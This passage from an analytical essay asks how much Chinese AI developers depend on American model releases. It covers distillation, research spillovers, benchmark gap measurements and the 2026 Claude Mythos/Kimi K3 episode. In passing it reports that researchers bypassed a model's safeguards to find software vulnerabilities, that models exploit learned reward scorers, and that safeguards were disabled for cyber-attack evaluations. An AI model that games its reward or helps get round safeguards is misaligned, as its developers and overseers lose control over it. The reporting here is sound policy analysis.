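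Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. This tenfold difference mainly reflects the two base models, so it doesn't show that going second cut the compute needed to add reasoning by a factor of ten. The guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards, and most of R1's total also went into its base model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1's reinforcement learning took.

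The cost of R1's own reinforcement learning is a better guide to what a copy costs. Epoch AI put it at about 6 × 10²³ operations, or $1 million, around a fifth of the cost of pre-training the base model. DeepSeek's own figure for R1-Zero is lower. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* contrasts the $1 million with the tens of millions of dollars that leading developers often spend on pre-training one model. A follower that already had a good base model could also start immediately, without months of pre-training.

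Copying was cheap partly because the method was new. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. A follower that learns of an idea after spending has risen that far may understand it but be unable to pay for it.

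The o1 case is weaker evidence about withheld models than the AlphaFold case, because OpenAI started selling an early version of o1 as soon as it announced the model. Some imitators trained on o1's answers. Nvidia and Microsoft later built reasoning models, but first trained them on text from R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, so those are largely cases of distillation. DeepSeek's experiment with a base model older than o1 suggests that o1's outputs weren't necessary to build a reasoning model.

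The four-month lag also counts only from OpenAI's announcement of o1. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and Epoch AI thinks it had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The true gap was therefore longer, perhaps much longer, and followers closed it quickly only after OpenAI had shown them what to build.

### Papers and open weights

A paper can tell a follower much more than that something works. *DeepSeek-R1* includes the training formula, the learning rate and the number of attempts per question. It also explains why DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to score answers to reasoning problems: models learn to exploit that kind of scoring during long training. DeepSeek had to use one for general questions, so it limited that part to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. A reader with enough hardware can apply all this immediately and skip some of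 the failed experiments.

Little of this material now comes from the leaders. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers have disclosed relatively little about how they train reasoning models, with DeepSeek the main exception. Google and OpenAI did publish earlier foundations of the field, including the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with compute). Followers would lose a great deal if the next idea of that importance stayed secret. But that loss depends more on whether leaders publish their research than on whether they sell their models, since they can do either without the other.

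Open weights can save a follower most of the cost of pre-training. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article about a visit to Beijing, reports claims that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 build on DeepSeek's open V3 and V3.2. One person said some in their organisation thought months of experiments could still get worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

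The article says these claims are unverified and gives reasons to doubt the simplest version of them. For example, Nvidia's documentation for Kimi K2.5 describes further pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens, starting from Moonshot's own base model.

American leaders can't cut off this channel by withholding their models, because the weights come from other followers. Those followers could cut it off by no longer publishing their weights, and Epoch AI points out that Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. If many Chinese developers do wait for DeepSeek, their progress also depends heavily on how fast DeepSeek can improve its base models.

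### People who change employer

Experienced researchers know things that papers leave out, such as which published methods fail at large scale and how to rescue an unstable training run. When they change jobs, their new employer can start using this knowledge immediately. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI as examples of people taking such knowledge from a leader to a follower. Withholding a model doesn't stop these moves, but it makes their timing more important, since a researcher who left before work on the model began can't describe it.

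Chinese followers are badly placed to learn by hiring researchers from American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are around twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

DeepSeek also has to keep its staff. *DeepSeek-R1* marks five of its nearly 200 authors as having left, none of them among the 18 core contributors. AI Proem heard rumors, without details, of rivals poaching important members of the team.

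Gossip spreads knowledge without anyone changing jobs, but it tends to stay local. Epoch AI notes that firms learn from others in the same region, which probably favours the leaders clustered around San Francisco. A leaked idea is therefore likely to reach another American leader before it reaches followers in Beijing or Hangzhou. They could still benefit if that second leader sold a model built on the idea.

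Theft of weights, code or research records is another channel, and it needs no release at all.

### Suppliers that sell to both sides

Developers buy much of their post-training data from outside companies, which employ people to write example answers, compare responses and demonstrate tasks. Competing developers can use the same supplier. According to the anonymous accounts in AI Proem, a leader might pay about $10 million for a high-quality dataset and negotiate one or two months of exclusive use. Zhipu, MiniMax and others can then allegedly buy part of the same dataset for $1 million to $2 million. The sources compared this to already having the answer keys to a quiz, and said the aim was to reach 80% to 90% of the capability for a tenth to a fifth of the cost.

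If this happens as described, it could be faster than distillation. The exclusive period may end while the leader is still training its model, so a follower could have the data before the leader releases anything. The data could also include cold-start demonstrations of long tasks, so getting it would partly replace the distillation that withholding prevents.

The evidence is thin because the accounts are second-hand and name no supplier or dataset. Leaders could also respond by paying for longer exclusivity, hiring the experts directly or having their own models write the tasks.

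### What economists have measured

Economists have tried for decades to measure spillovers between companies. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research and development (R&D) by 10%. The estimate originates in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013), which studied American firms.

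They measured how similar two firms' technologies were by the overlap in their patents. For each firm, they added up all other firms' accumulated R&D, giving more weight to firms with similar patents. They calculated a second sum for firms that sold in the same markets, because a competitor's research can take away customers as well as provide ideas. These two effects can offset each other, so a study that combines them can miss both.

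An early draft put the rise in market value at 2.4%, within Epoch AI's range. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) quote an estimate from the final paper equivalent to about 3.7%. When they repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and almost three times as many firms, they got about 3.1%.

However, excitement about a technology can push up both research spending and share prices without any firm learning from another. To account for this, Lucking and colleagues looked only at changes in R&D caused by tax credits, and the effect fell to about 1%. They also found that when related research grew by 10%, firms sold about 2.3% more with the same workers, capital and R&D of their own. This productivity estimate rose to 2.8% when the analysis used the tax credits.

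Epoch AI takes the 2% to 3% as a sign that spillovers can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, though it admits that the figures aren't directly comparable. The comparison is weak, partly because market value doesn't measure how many months a model is behind. The study also estimates the effect of slightly more outside research when nearly all of that research is already available, so it can't show what happens when a major source disappears. Taken literally, its formula implies that a firm would have no value if everyone else stopped doing research.

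The study also counts all of a firm's R&D, no matter how much of it the firm keeps secret. Its estimate therefore can't account for what changes when a leader withholds its models, which is that the leader continues its research but shares less of it.

Economic research supports the general claim that companies learn a great deal from each other. Lucking and colleagues estimate that R&D brings a return of 57.7% to the economy as a whole but only 13.6% to the firm that pays for it. These estimates don't show how much of that difference would remain under secrecy in AI.

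### Leaders copy too

Spillovers can help the leader as much as the follower. Epoch AI argues that a leader can copy its followers too, especially if they publish their weights, and that large American developers still follow the academic literature. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. DeepSeek invented a method for comparing groups of attempts that removes the need for a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, which an older technique required. A leader that reads the paper can use the method to save the same memory. If an idea makes both sides twice as efficient, a leader with ten times the follower's compute keeps that tenfold advantage.

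Followers still have more to learn than the leader, which has by definition already done things they haven't. But a leader that publishes nothing can keep reading everything its open competitors publish, so knowledge spillovers increasingly run from the followers to the leader. The followers could also stop publishing, but they would then lose what they learn from one another.

Their budgets also suggest that copying has limits. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would have little reason to spend so much on experiments if they could just adopt the leaders' methods. Some of those experiments may be attempts to make a borrowed idea work, which they would still have to do after hearing about a breakthrough.

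### Many small improvements

Reasoning models were easy to copy because most of the gain came from one idea. Much of the progress in AI comes instead from many small changes to data, architecture and training. If a leader finds 50 changes that each improve efficiency by 3%, the combined gain is a factor of about 4.4 (1.03⁵⁰). A follower that hears only the total doesn't learn which changes to make, and if it finds half of them, it gains only a factor of 2.1. Changes to pre-training also take longer to adopt than reasoning did. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood them immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would move further ahead.

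In a November 2024 essay, Gwern similarly predicted that one or two keen research groups could easily catch up with a model trained on 128 chips, but that it might be much harder to match one that had trained itself on a million. R1's release two months later provided little evidence about the million-chip case. It seemed to show that catching up was still easy, but R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 512 chips.

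AI-led research could make the small improvements even harder to copy. If a leader's models ran thousands of experiments and kept hundreds of useful changes, perhaps no employee would understand them all. A researcher who moved to a competitor could describe the general approach but not reproduce the result, and no paper would describe the changes. They would be recorded mainly in the company's code, which a thief could still copy. Followers could also use their own AI systems to look for similar improvements, although weaker models and fewer chips would slow them down.

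### What a withheld model gives away

A leader can withhold a model and still describe it publicly. DeepMind did this with AlphaFold 2, and its short description was enough for a strong competitor to come close to matching the model. Rivals learn less from test scores, but they can still see how large an improvement is possible and on which tasks.

OpenAI has also published mathematical proofs found by models that the public can't use. Each proof gives a follower a hard problem and a worked solution, and some are written so that a computer can check them. But a finished proof doesn't show the failed attempts or how OpenAI trained the model. A few proofs would make a very small training set. They are more useful as evidence that a large investment in mathematical reasoning can succeed.

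Companies have also begun to publish measurements of how AI affects their own research. In a September podcast, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, pointed to OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month. The report suggests that such tools are worth using, but it doesn't show competitors how to build better ones. Denain doubted that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic were then seeing anything specific that would justify much more alarm than the public evidence did. But he said they might be watching internal measures, such as how much compute a new training method saves, that would reveal an acceleration before any finished model did.

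If a leader said nothing, followers would have to rely on leaks. The rumour about Anthropic rebuilding o1 reached Epoch AI by word of mouth, so news of a success can get out of a company informally. Someone could pass on "reinforcement learning on checkable problems works" in conversation, but fifty small changes to a training run are too many to pass on that way. A follower that heard only that the changes existed would have to find them for itself.

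## What the measured gap says about dependence on releases

No follower has published how much of its progress came from distillation, from borrowed ideas or from its own research, but outsiders can measure the combined result by running leaders' and followers' models on the same tests. American models have led since 2023, with the best Chinese models usually some months behind. Such a short, steady gap could mean either that Chinese developers depend on American releases or that they are strong enough to keep up without them.

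### The gap since 2023

The most useful long series comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Simply averaging the benchmarks would work badly, because developers report different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The ECI relies instead on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a Substack article, describes how it works. The method estimates a capability C for each model, plus a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, and picks the values that best fit all the known scores at once:

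expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1 (an invented value), a model five points more capable should score 62%, and a model ten points more capable should score 73%.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, tracks the gap on this scale. The American lead was about 26 points in September 2023. It fell to about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew to about 9 by November 2025. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the lead was 5 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. SCSP read the figures up to November 2025 off a chart by eye, so a difference of one point in them means little. The Substack article gives the two models lower scores, 160 and a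 preliminary 155.5, but the gap is nearly the same.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. "Roughly steady" is a generous description of that gap. Measured in points, it shrank by almost nine tenths in 16 months, tripled over the next ten months, and then nearly halved. It has stayed within a fairly narrow band only since early 2025.

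Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Percentages like these are hard to convert into months. They can also make the follower look closer than it is when the test has a maximum score. For example, a model that scores 94 out of 100 is only three points behind one that scores 97, but it makes twice as many mistakes. In a remark that Epoch AI quoted in April, Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, said the gap might actually be widening.

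The gap between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, is not quite the same as the gap between American and Chinese models, since some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Before R1, the best downloadable model was Microsoft's Phi-4. Epoch AI found that it scored 20 percentage points lower than OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond and 29 points lower on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

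*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures. Raschka measured an open-weight model's lag from the day a public closed model first scored as high to the day the developer published the open model's weights. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

| Open model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out |
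|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 175 days |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so measuring it on release day makes followers look closer than they usually are.

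Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. They measured how long open models took to catch up with the first closed model of each era, such as the first reasoning model. Raschka's lags do not halve in this way, but he compared each open release with whichever closed model first reached its level.

### How one model can be six weeks or six months behind

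The figures below, all for Kimi K3 in July 2026, show how much a measured lag depends on the test and the method. Raschka calculated the figure based on the Progress Index, and the others come from the Substack article.

| Method | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| The same index, using trend lines for each country | 2.9 |
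| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on the day the weights came out | 3.1 |
| ECI, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, using trend lines for each country | 6.1 |

The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short programming tasks, at which K3 is very good. The ECI also covers subjects in which K3 is weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The forecast also depends on the index, since the trend lines in the Substack article show China overtaking America in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

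All five figures measure a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* predicts that a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed.

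Benchmark tuning makes the measured gap harder to interpret. A developer can raise its score on a well-known test without making its model much better at anything else. It can build reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the test questions, or choose settings that suit the test and publish only the favorable results. The questions may also enter the training data by accident, since many are on the web. Followers may be more tempted than leaders to tune for benchmarks because they gain more from a headline about catching up, but leaders do it too.

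*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Tuning could explain the four-month difference, because benchmarks with secret questions are harder to tune for. The difference could also arise if the private benchmarks happen to cover subjects that open models do badly on.

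Distillation may also distort the scores. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but lack the full ability of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and cited the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. DeepSeek's experiments with small Qwen models give the memorandum some support, since distillation improved the models far more at contest mathematics than at science. If that is typical, public tests overstate both how close followers are and how much distillation has helped them.

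### Where the nine months came from

A larger figure began to circulate in late November 2026, when the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible gap of up to nine months in its headline. The article mentioned export controls and Chinese chips as well as a crackdown on distillation. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported a Mozilla estimate of four months for Chinese open models, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so a reader could easily have concluded that the gap had doubled.

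The nine-month gap is a conditional forecast, not a measurement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, traces the figure to an article in The Information, a technology news site, about internal discussions at DeepSeek in October. Researchers there estimated that the gap could widen to nine months, from about three to six, if American companies shut off distillation completely. The estimate predates the American rule of 19 November that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

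The forecast is still useful because DeepSeek's researchers know far better than outsiders how much American models' outputs help their own, and they had less reason to exaggerate among themselves than in public. They expected to lose three to six months, which is serious but wouldn't end fast following. Shutting off distillation completely is also harsher than withholding the newest model, because followers would lose access to the older models' outputs too.

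### What the public gap leaves out

Every lag described so far, except the forecast about Mythos Preview, is counted from the day a leader released a model, so it measures the public gap. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap is the public gap plus the release lag of the model that the follower has matched. For K3 on the ECI, that model is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released about five months before K3.

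Companies seldom disclose when their staff began using a model, but Anthropic revealed that its staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April, when it gave some partners access. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which, according to the Substack article, is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. The measured lag of a follower that matched this level of ability would therefore be six weeks longer if counted from staff access than if counted from the announcement, and 15 weeks longer than if counted from the public release.

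In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models is < 2 months*, two people disagree about how to measure the gap. One notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The other replies that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 no more than a couple of weeks before releasing it, and puts the true gap at about six months. Followers also have release lags, which a strict comparison of internal models would subtract from the gap. These lags are probably shorter than the leaders', partly because American companies spend longer on safety tests, which could add another month, according to the Substack article.

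The public gap can shrink when leaders take longer to release their best models, because followers keep improving while the best public model stays the same. The Substack article suggests that this explains much of K3's apparent success, since OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models at the time. A shrinking public gap may therefore mean that followers are catching up or that leaders are withholding their models for longer.

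### Two followers with the same gap

A small model shows why a steady gap says so little about dependence. Its values are invented for illustration. The leader gains g points a year on an index like the ECI. Each year the follower gains

h + s × max(0, P − F)

where P is the score of the best released model and F is the follower's own score. Homegrown progress is h. The other term is what the follower learns from releases, which is proportional to how far ahead the best released model is. The rate s covers distillation and everything else a follower gets from a release. Once the follower has passed the best released model, the term is zero.

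If the leader releases its models promptly, P rises by g points a year. The gap P − F then grows by g − h − s(P − F) points a year, and it stops growing when

P − F = (g − h) / s

The gap is stable because the follower's speed depends on how much it has left to copy. The follower speeds up when the leader pulls further ahead and slows down when the gap narrows.

A value of g = 15 is close to the ECI trends that the Substack article calculated for OpenAI (14.3 points a year), Moonshot (13.8) and Zhipu (16.2). At that rate, the gap for a self-reliant follower with h = 10 and s = 1 settles at (15 − 10) / 1 = 5 points. The gap for a dependent follower with h = 3 and s = 2.4 settles at the same size, since (15 − 3) / 2.4 = 5. Both trail the leader by four months and gain 15 points a year, but the self-reliant follower gets a third of its progress from releases and the dependent follower gets four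 fifths. Any pair of values with h + 5s = 15 would produce the same gap, so repeated measurements of a steady gap can't show which pair is correct.

If every leader stops releasing models, the leader still gains 15 points a year in private. The self-reliant follower passes the last released model after about five months and then gains 10 points a year. The dependent follower takes about eight months to pass it and then gains only 3 points a year.

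| Time since releases stopped | True gap, self-reliant follower | True gap, dependent follower | Self-reliant follower's lead over the last release | Dependent follower's lead over the last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 5.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| 6 months | 6.6 | 8.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 1 year | 9.1 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 14.1 | 26.0 | 15.9 | 4.0 |

After two years the self-reliant follower is about 14 points behind, or 11 months at the leader's pace. The dependent follower is about 26 points behind, or 21 months. If the leader's research also sped up, both gaps would be larger.

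But for the first six months, the two true gaps differ by only 1.6 points. The 90% confidence interval for K3's preliminary ECI score was more than four points wide, so even someone who knew the leader's internal scores would have trouble distinguishing the two followers that early. Outsiders, who see only released models, would see both followers overtake the best American model on sale, even while the dependent follower was falling far behind the leader's internal models.

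The model underestimates followers by assuming that they learn nothing more from the leader after passing its last release, even though people still change jobs and gossip. Suppose that half of the dependent follower's learning rate, or 1.2, comes through channels that track the leader's internal progress. Its true gap then stops growing at (15 − 3) / 1.2 = 10 points, or eight months. Even a fairly slow leak limits how far the leader can get ahead if it grows with the true gap.

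If the gap settles at a new level when distillation stops, that level depends on how much of s is left. Widening from six months to the nine that DeepSeek forecasts would mean that distillation had supplied a third of what the follower learned from the leader, and widening from three to nine would mean two thirds. These fractions are the same for any value of h, so even if DeepSeek's forecast is exactly right, it doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would progress on their own.

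The gap could stay steady even if followers learned nothing from releases. In April, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in capabilities had stayed about the same because the gap in compute had. If a model gains a fixed number of points each time its developer's compute doubles, two developers whose compute grows at the same rate will stay the same number of points apart without copying anything. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that America has about nine times as much compute as China and considers this, more than a research lead of a few months, its real edge. If compute alone explained the steady gap, then in the model h would equal g, s would be zero, and withholding would not change the gap.

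The gap's history gives some reason to doubt that s is zero or small. In the model, an unusually large gap shrinks towards its normal size, and it shrinks faster when s is high. The gap was 26 points in September 2023. After 16 months, the self-reliant follower would have been about 10.5 points behind and the dependent follower about 6. The real gap in January 2025 was about 3, so the dependent follower fits better. But Chinese companies were then building up their laboratories almost from nothing, which would have raised h for a while and closed the gap just as well. The gap later grew to 9 points, which would not have happened to either follower with fixed values of s and h.

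### Data that could separate them

In a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) start from the same difficulty. They are interested in pacing, a deliberate slowdown by American companies to leave more time for safety work, and argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. To approach it, they divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The table lists their components and adds what would probably happen to each if leaders withheld their best models.

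| Component | Category | If leaders withhold their best models |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic compute, talent and data | Homegrown | Continues |
| Smuggled compute | US-derived | Continues |
| Purchased training environments | US-derived | Continues while suppliers sell to both sides |
| Espionage and returning researchers | US-derived | Continues, and is worth more |
| Distillation from American models | US-derived | Limited to older models |
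| Help from American models with research | US-derived | Limited to older models |

Only the last two rows depend on releases, so an estimate of everything China gets from America would overstate what withholding could take away. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is comparatively easy to stop.

The effects of pacing and withholding both depend on h. If the leader slowed from 15 points a year to 8 but kept releasing promptly, the self-reliant follower, which makes 10 points of progress a year on its own, would overtake the leader. The dependent follower would settle about 2 points behind. A dependent China would therefore make pacing safer for America and withholding more effective.

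The speed of progress could be a sign of distillation. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds that since about August to October 2025, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. It suggests as a possibility that large-scale distillation began around then, but doesn't put much weight on this evidence because catching up may be easier than leading, the index covers skills that reinforcement learning readily improves, and the comparison selects the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

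A sudden change in access is more informative. According to Parekh, OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say that the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The new chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so for about two months distillation was harder while the rules on overseas chips stayed the same. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in that period, and the model was closer to the frontier than K3 had been. This is evidence against heavy dependence, but it is weak because Moonshot may have collected its training data before September.

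Zhipu's experience suggests the opposite. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Estimating s requires this sort of evidence, but this account comes from a single anonymous source, and GLM-5.5 might have run late anyway because of its size, roughly 3 trillion parameters.

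From here on, the effects of the chip rule and the safeguards will be difficult to tell apart. The same source said the chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot, which trained K3 largely on chips outside China, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If both companies fall behind in 2027, either the rule or the safeguards could be the cause. Comparing followers could help. The safeguards should mainly hurt companies that distilled heavily but used domestic chips, while the rule should mainly hurt those that distilled little but rented chips abroad. Researchers would need to know when each company collected its data, when it began training and where its chips were.

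Controlled experiments would avoid the problem. A developer could train the same base model twice with the same compute, once with a leader's outputs and once without, and test both versions on new, private questions. DeepSeek's comparison of two Qwen models came close to this, but the teacher was DeepSeek's own model. A leader such as Anthropic or OpenAI could run a more realistic version by giving one of its teams a follower's budget and only the text that a paying customer sees. This would measure how much distillation helps a follower, but not the effect of ideas and staff moving between companies.

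The most direct evidence of how fast a follower can progress on its own would be its pace after it had passed every released model. Measuring that pace would not require the scores of the leader's withheld models. In the illustrative model, the self-reliant follower slows from 15 points a year to 10, and the dependent follower slows to 3. A year of such data would probably distinguish them, even with an index as imprecise as the ECI. But the data would exist only if all the leaders withheld their new models at the same time, and through 2026 they kept selling new models that were better than anything the followers had.

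## The 2026 test: Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

Events in 2026 came close to testing how withholding a model affects a follower. Anthropic kept its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public for about two months. Five weeks after Anthropic began selling a model of similar ability, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which nearly matched it on many tests. This was a loose natural experiment. Outside events changed what Moonshot could use, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling somewhat weaker models throughout, and no similar company had access to Mythos Preview from April to serve as a comparison.

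### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners, such as companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 9 June it released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale.

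Fable 5 stayed on sale for three days. On 12 June the US government put both models under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then trained a filter against the Amazon researchers' technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

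The table adds rival models' launch dates, taken from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and the release date of K3's weights, taken from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff have a version of Mythos Preview | 142 |
| 7 April | Partners get Mythos Preview | 100 |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 |
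| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 37 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches Fable 5 off | 34 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 15 |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | 0 |
| 27 July | Moonshot releases K3's weights | – |

The public therefore had Fable 5 for about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and 15 in July, and only in a restricted version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watch each conversation, and when they block a cybersecurity request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, reports that when Fable 5 was released in June, it also gave degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI models.

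### How close K3 came

Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks. By the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot itself ranked K3 below Fable 5 and Sol overall in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), and admitted that users would notice a gap.

The choice of tests probably favours K3. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 cover agentic work or vision, and none covers cybersecurity, biology, very long documents or advanced mathematics. Moonshot also ran K3 at its highest effort setting throughout. Fable 5 was at a disadvantage on at least one test, a set of long programming jobs called SWE Marathon. Its safeguards intervened on 35% of the tasks, so K3's result there was partly a comparison with Opus 4.8. Moonshot acknowledges that the interventions may have lowered Fable 5's score.

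Independent testers also put K3 close behind the two leaders. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, Elo rating) | 1,668 | 1,743 | 1,760 |
| Cost per task on the Intelligence Index | $0.95 | $1.04 | $2.75 |

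The best earlier open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. On GDPval-AA, an automatic judge compares two models' work on the same task. K3 trails Fable 5 by 92 points on this test, so under the usual Elo formula it would win about 37% of their comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(92/400))). K3 came first on a test of automated office work and on a leaderboard where developers choose between two web pages.

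K3 looks weaker on broader or harder tests. It scored about five points below Fable 5 on the ECI, a gap of several months. After collecting early users' reports, the blogger thezvi judged in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. Some users ranked it with Fable 5 and Sol, while others found it capable but unreliable on difficult work. One user gave three models a hard machine-learning design problem. K3's answer was complicated and unworkable, an OpenAI model's was complicated but workable, and Fable 5's was simple and workable.

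K3 did worst in cybersecurity. The scores quoted in news reports come from a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The test used two tasks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

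| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is the source for the American percentage and GLM-5.2's zero. K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. These results are preliminary and come from few tests, because Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited what the institutes could run. The simulated network also had no defenders.

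The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, to measure the most the models could do. The comparison therefore shows how far K3 was from abilities that the leaders had built but were not selling, which is closer to the true gap than most benchmarks get.

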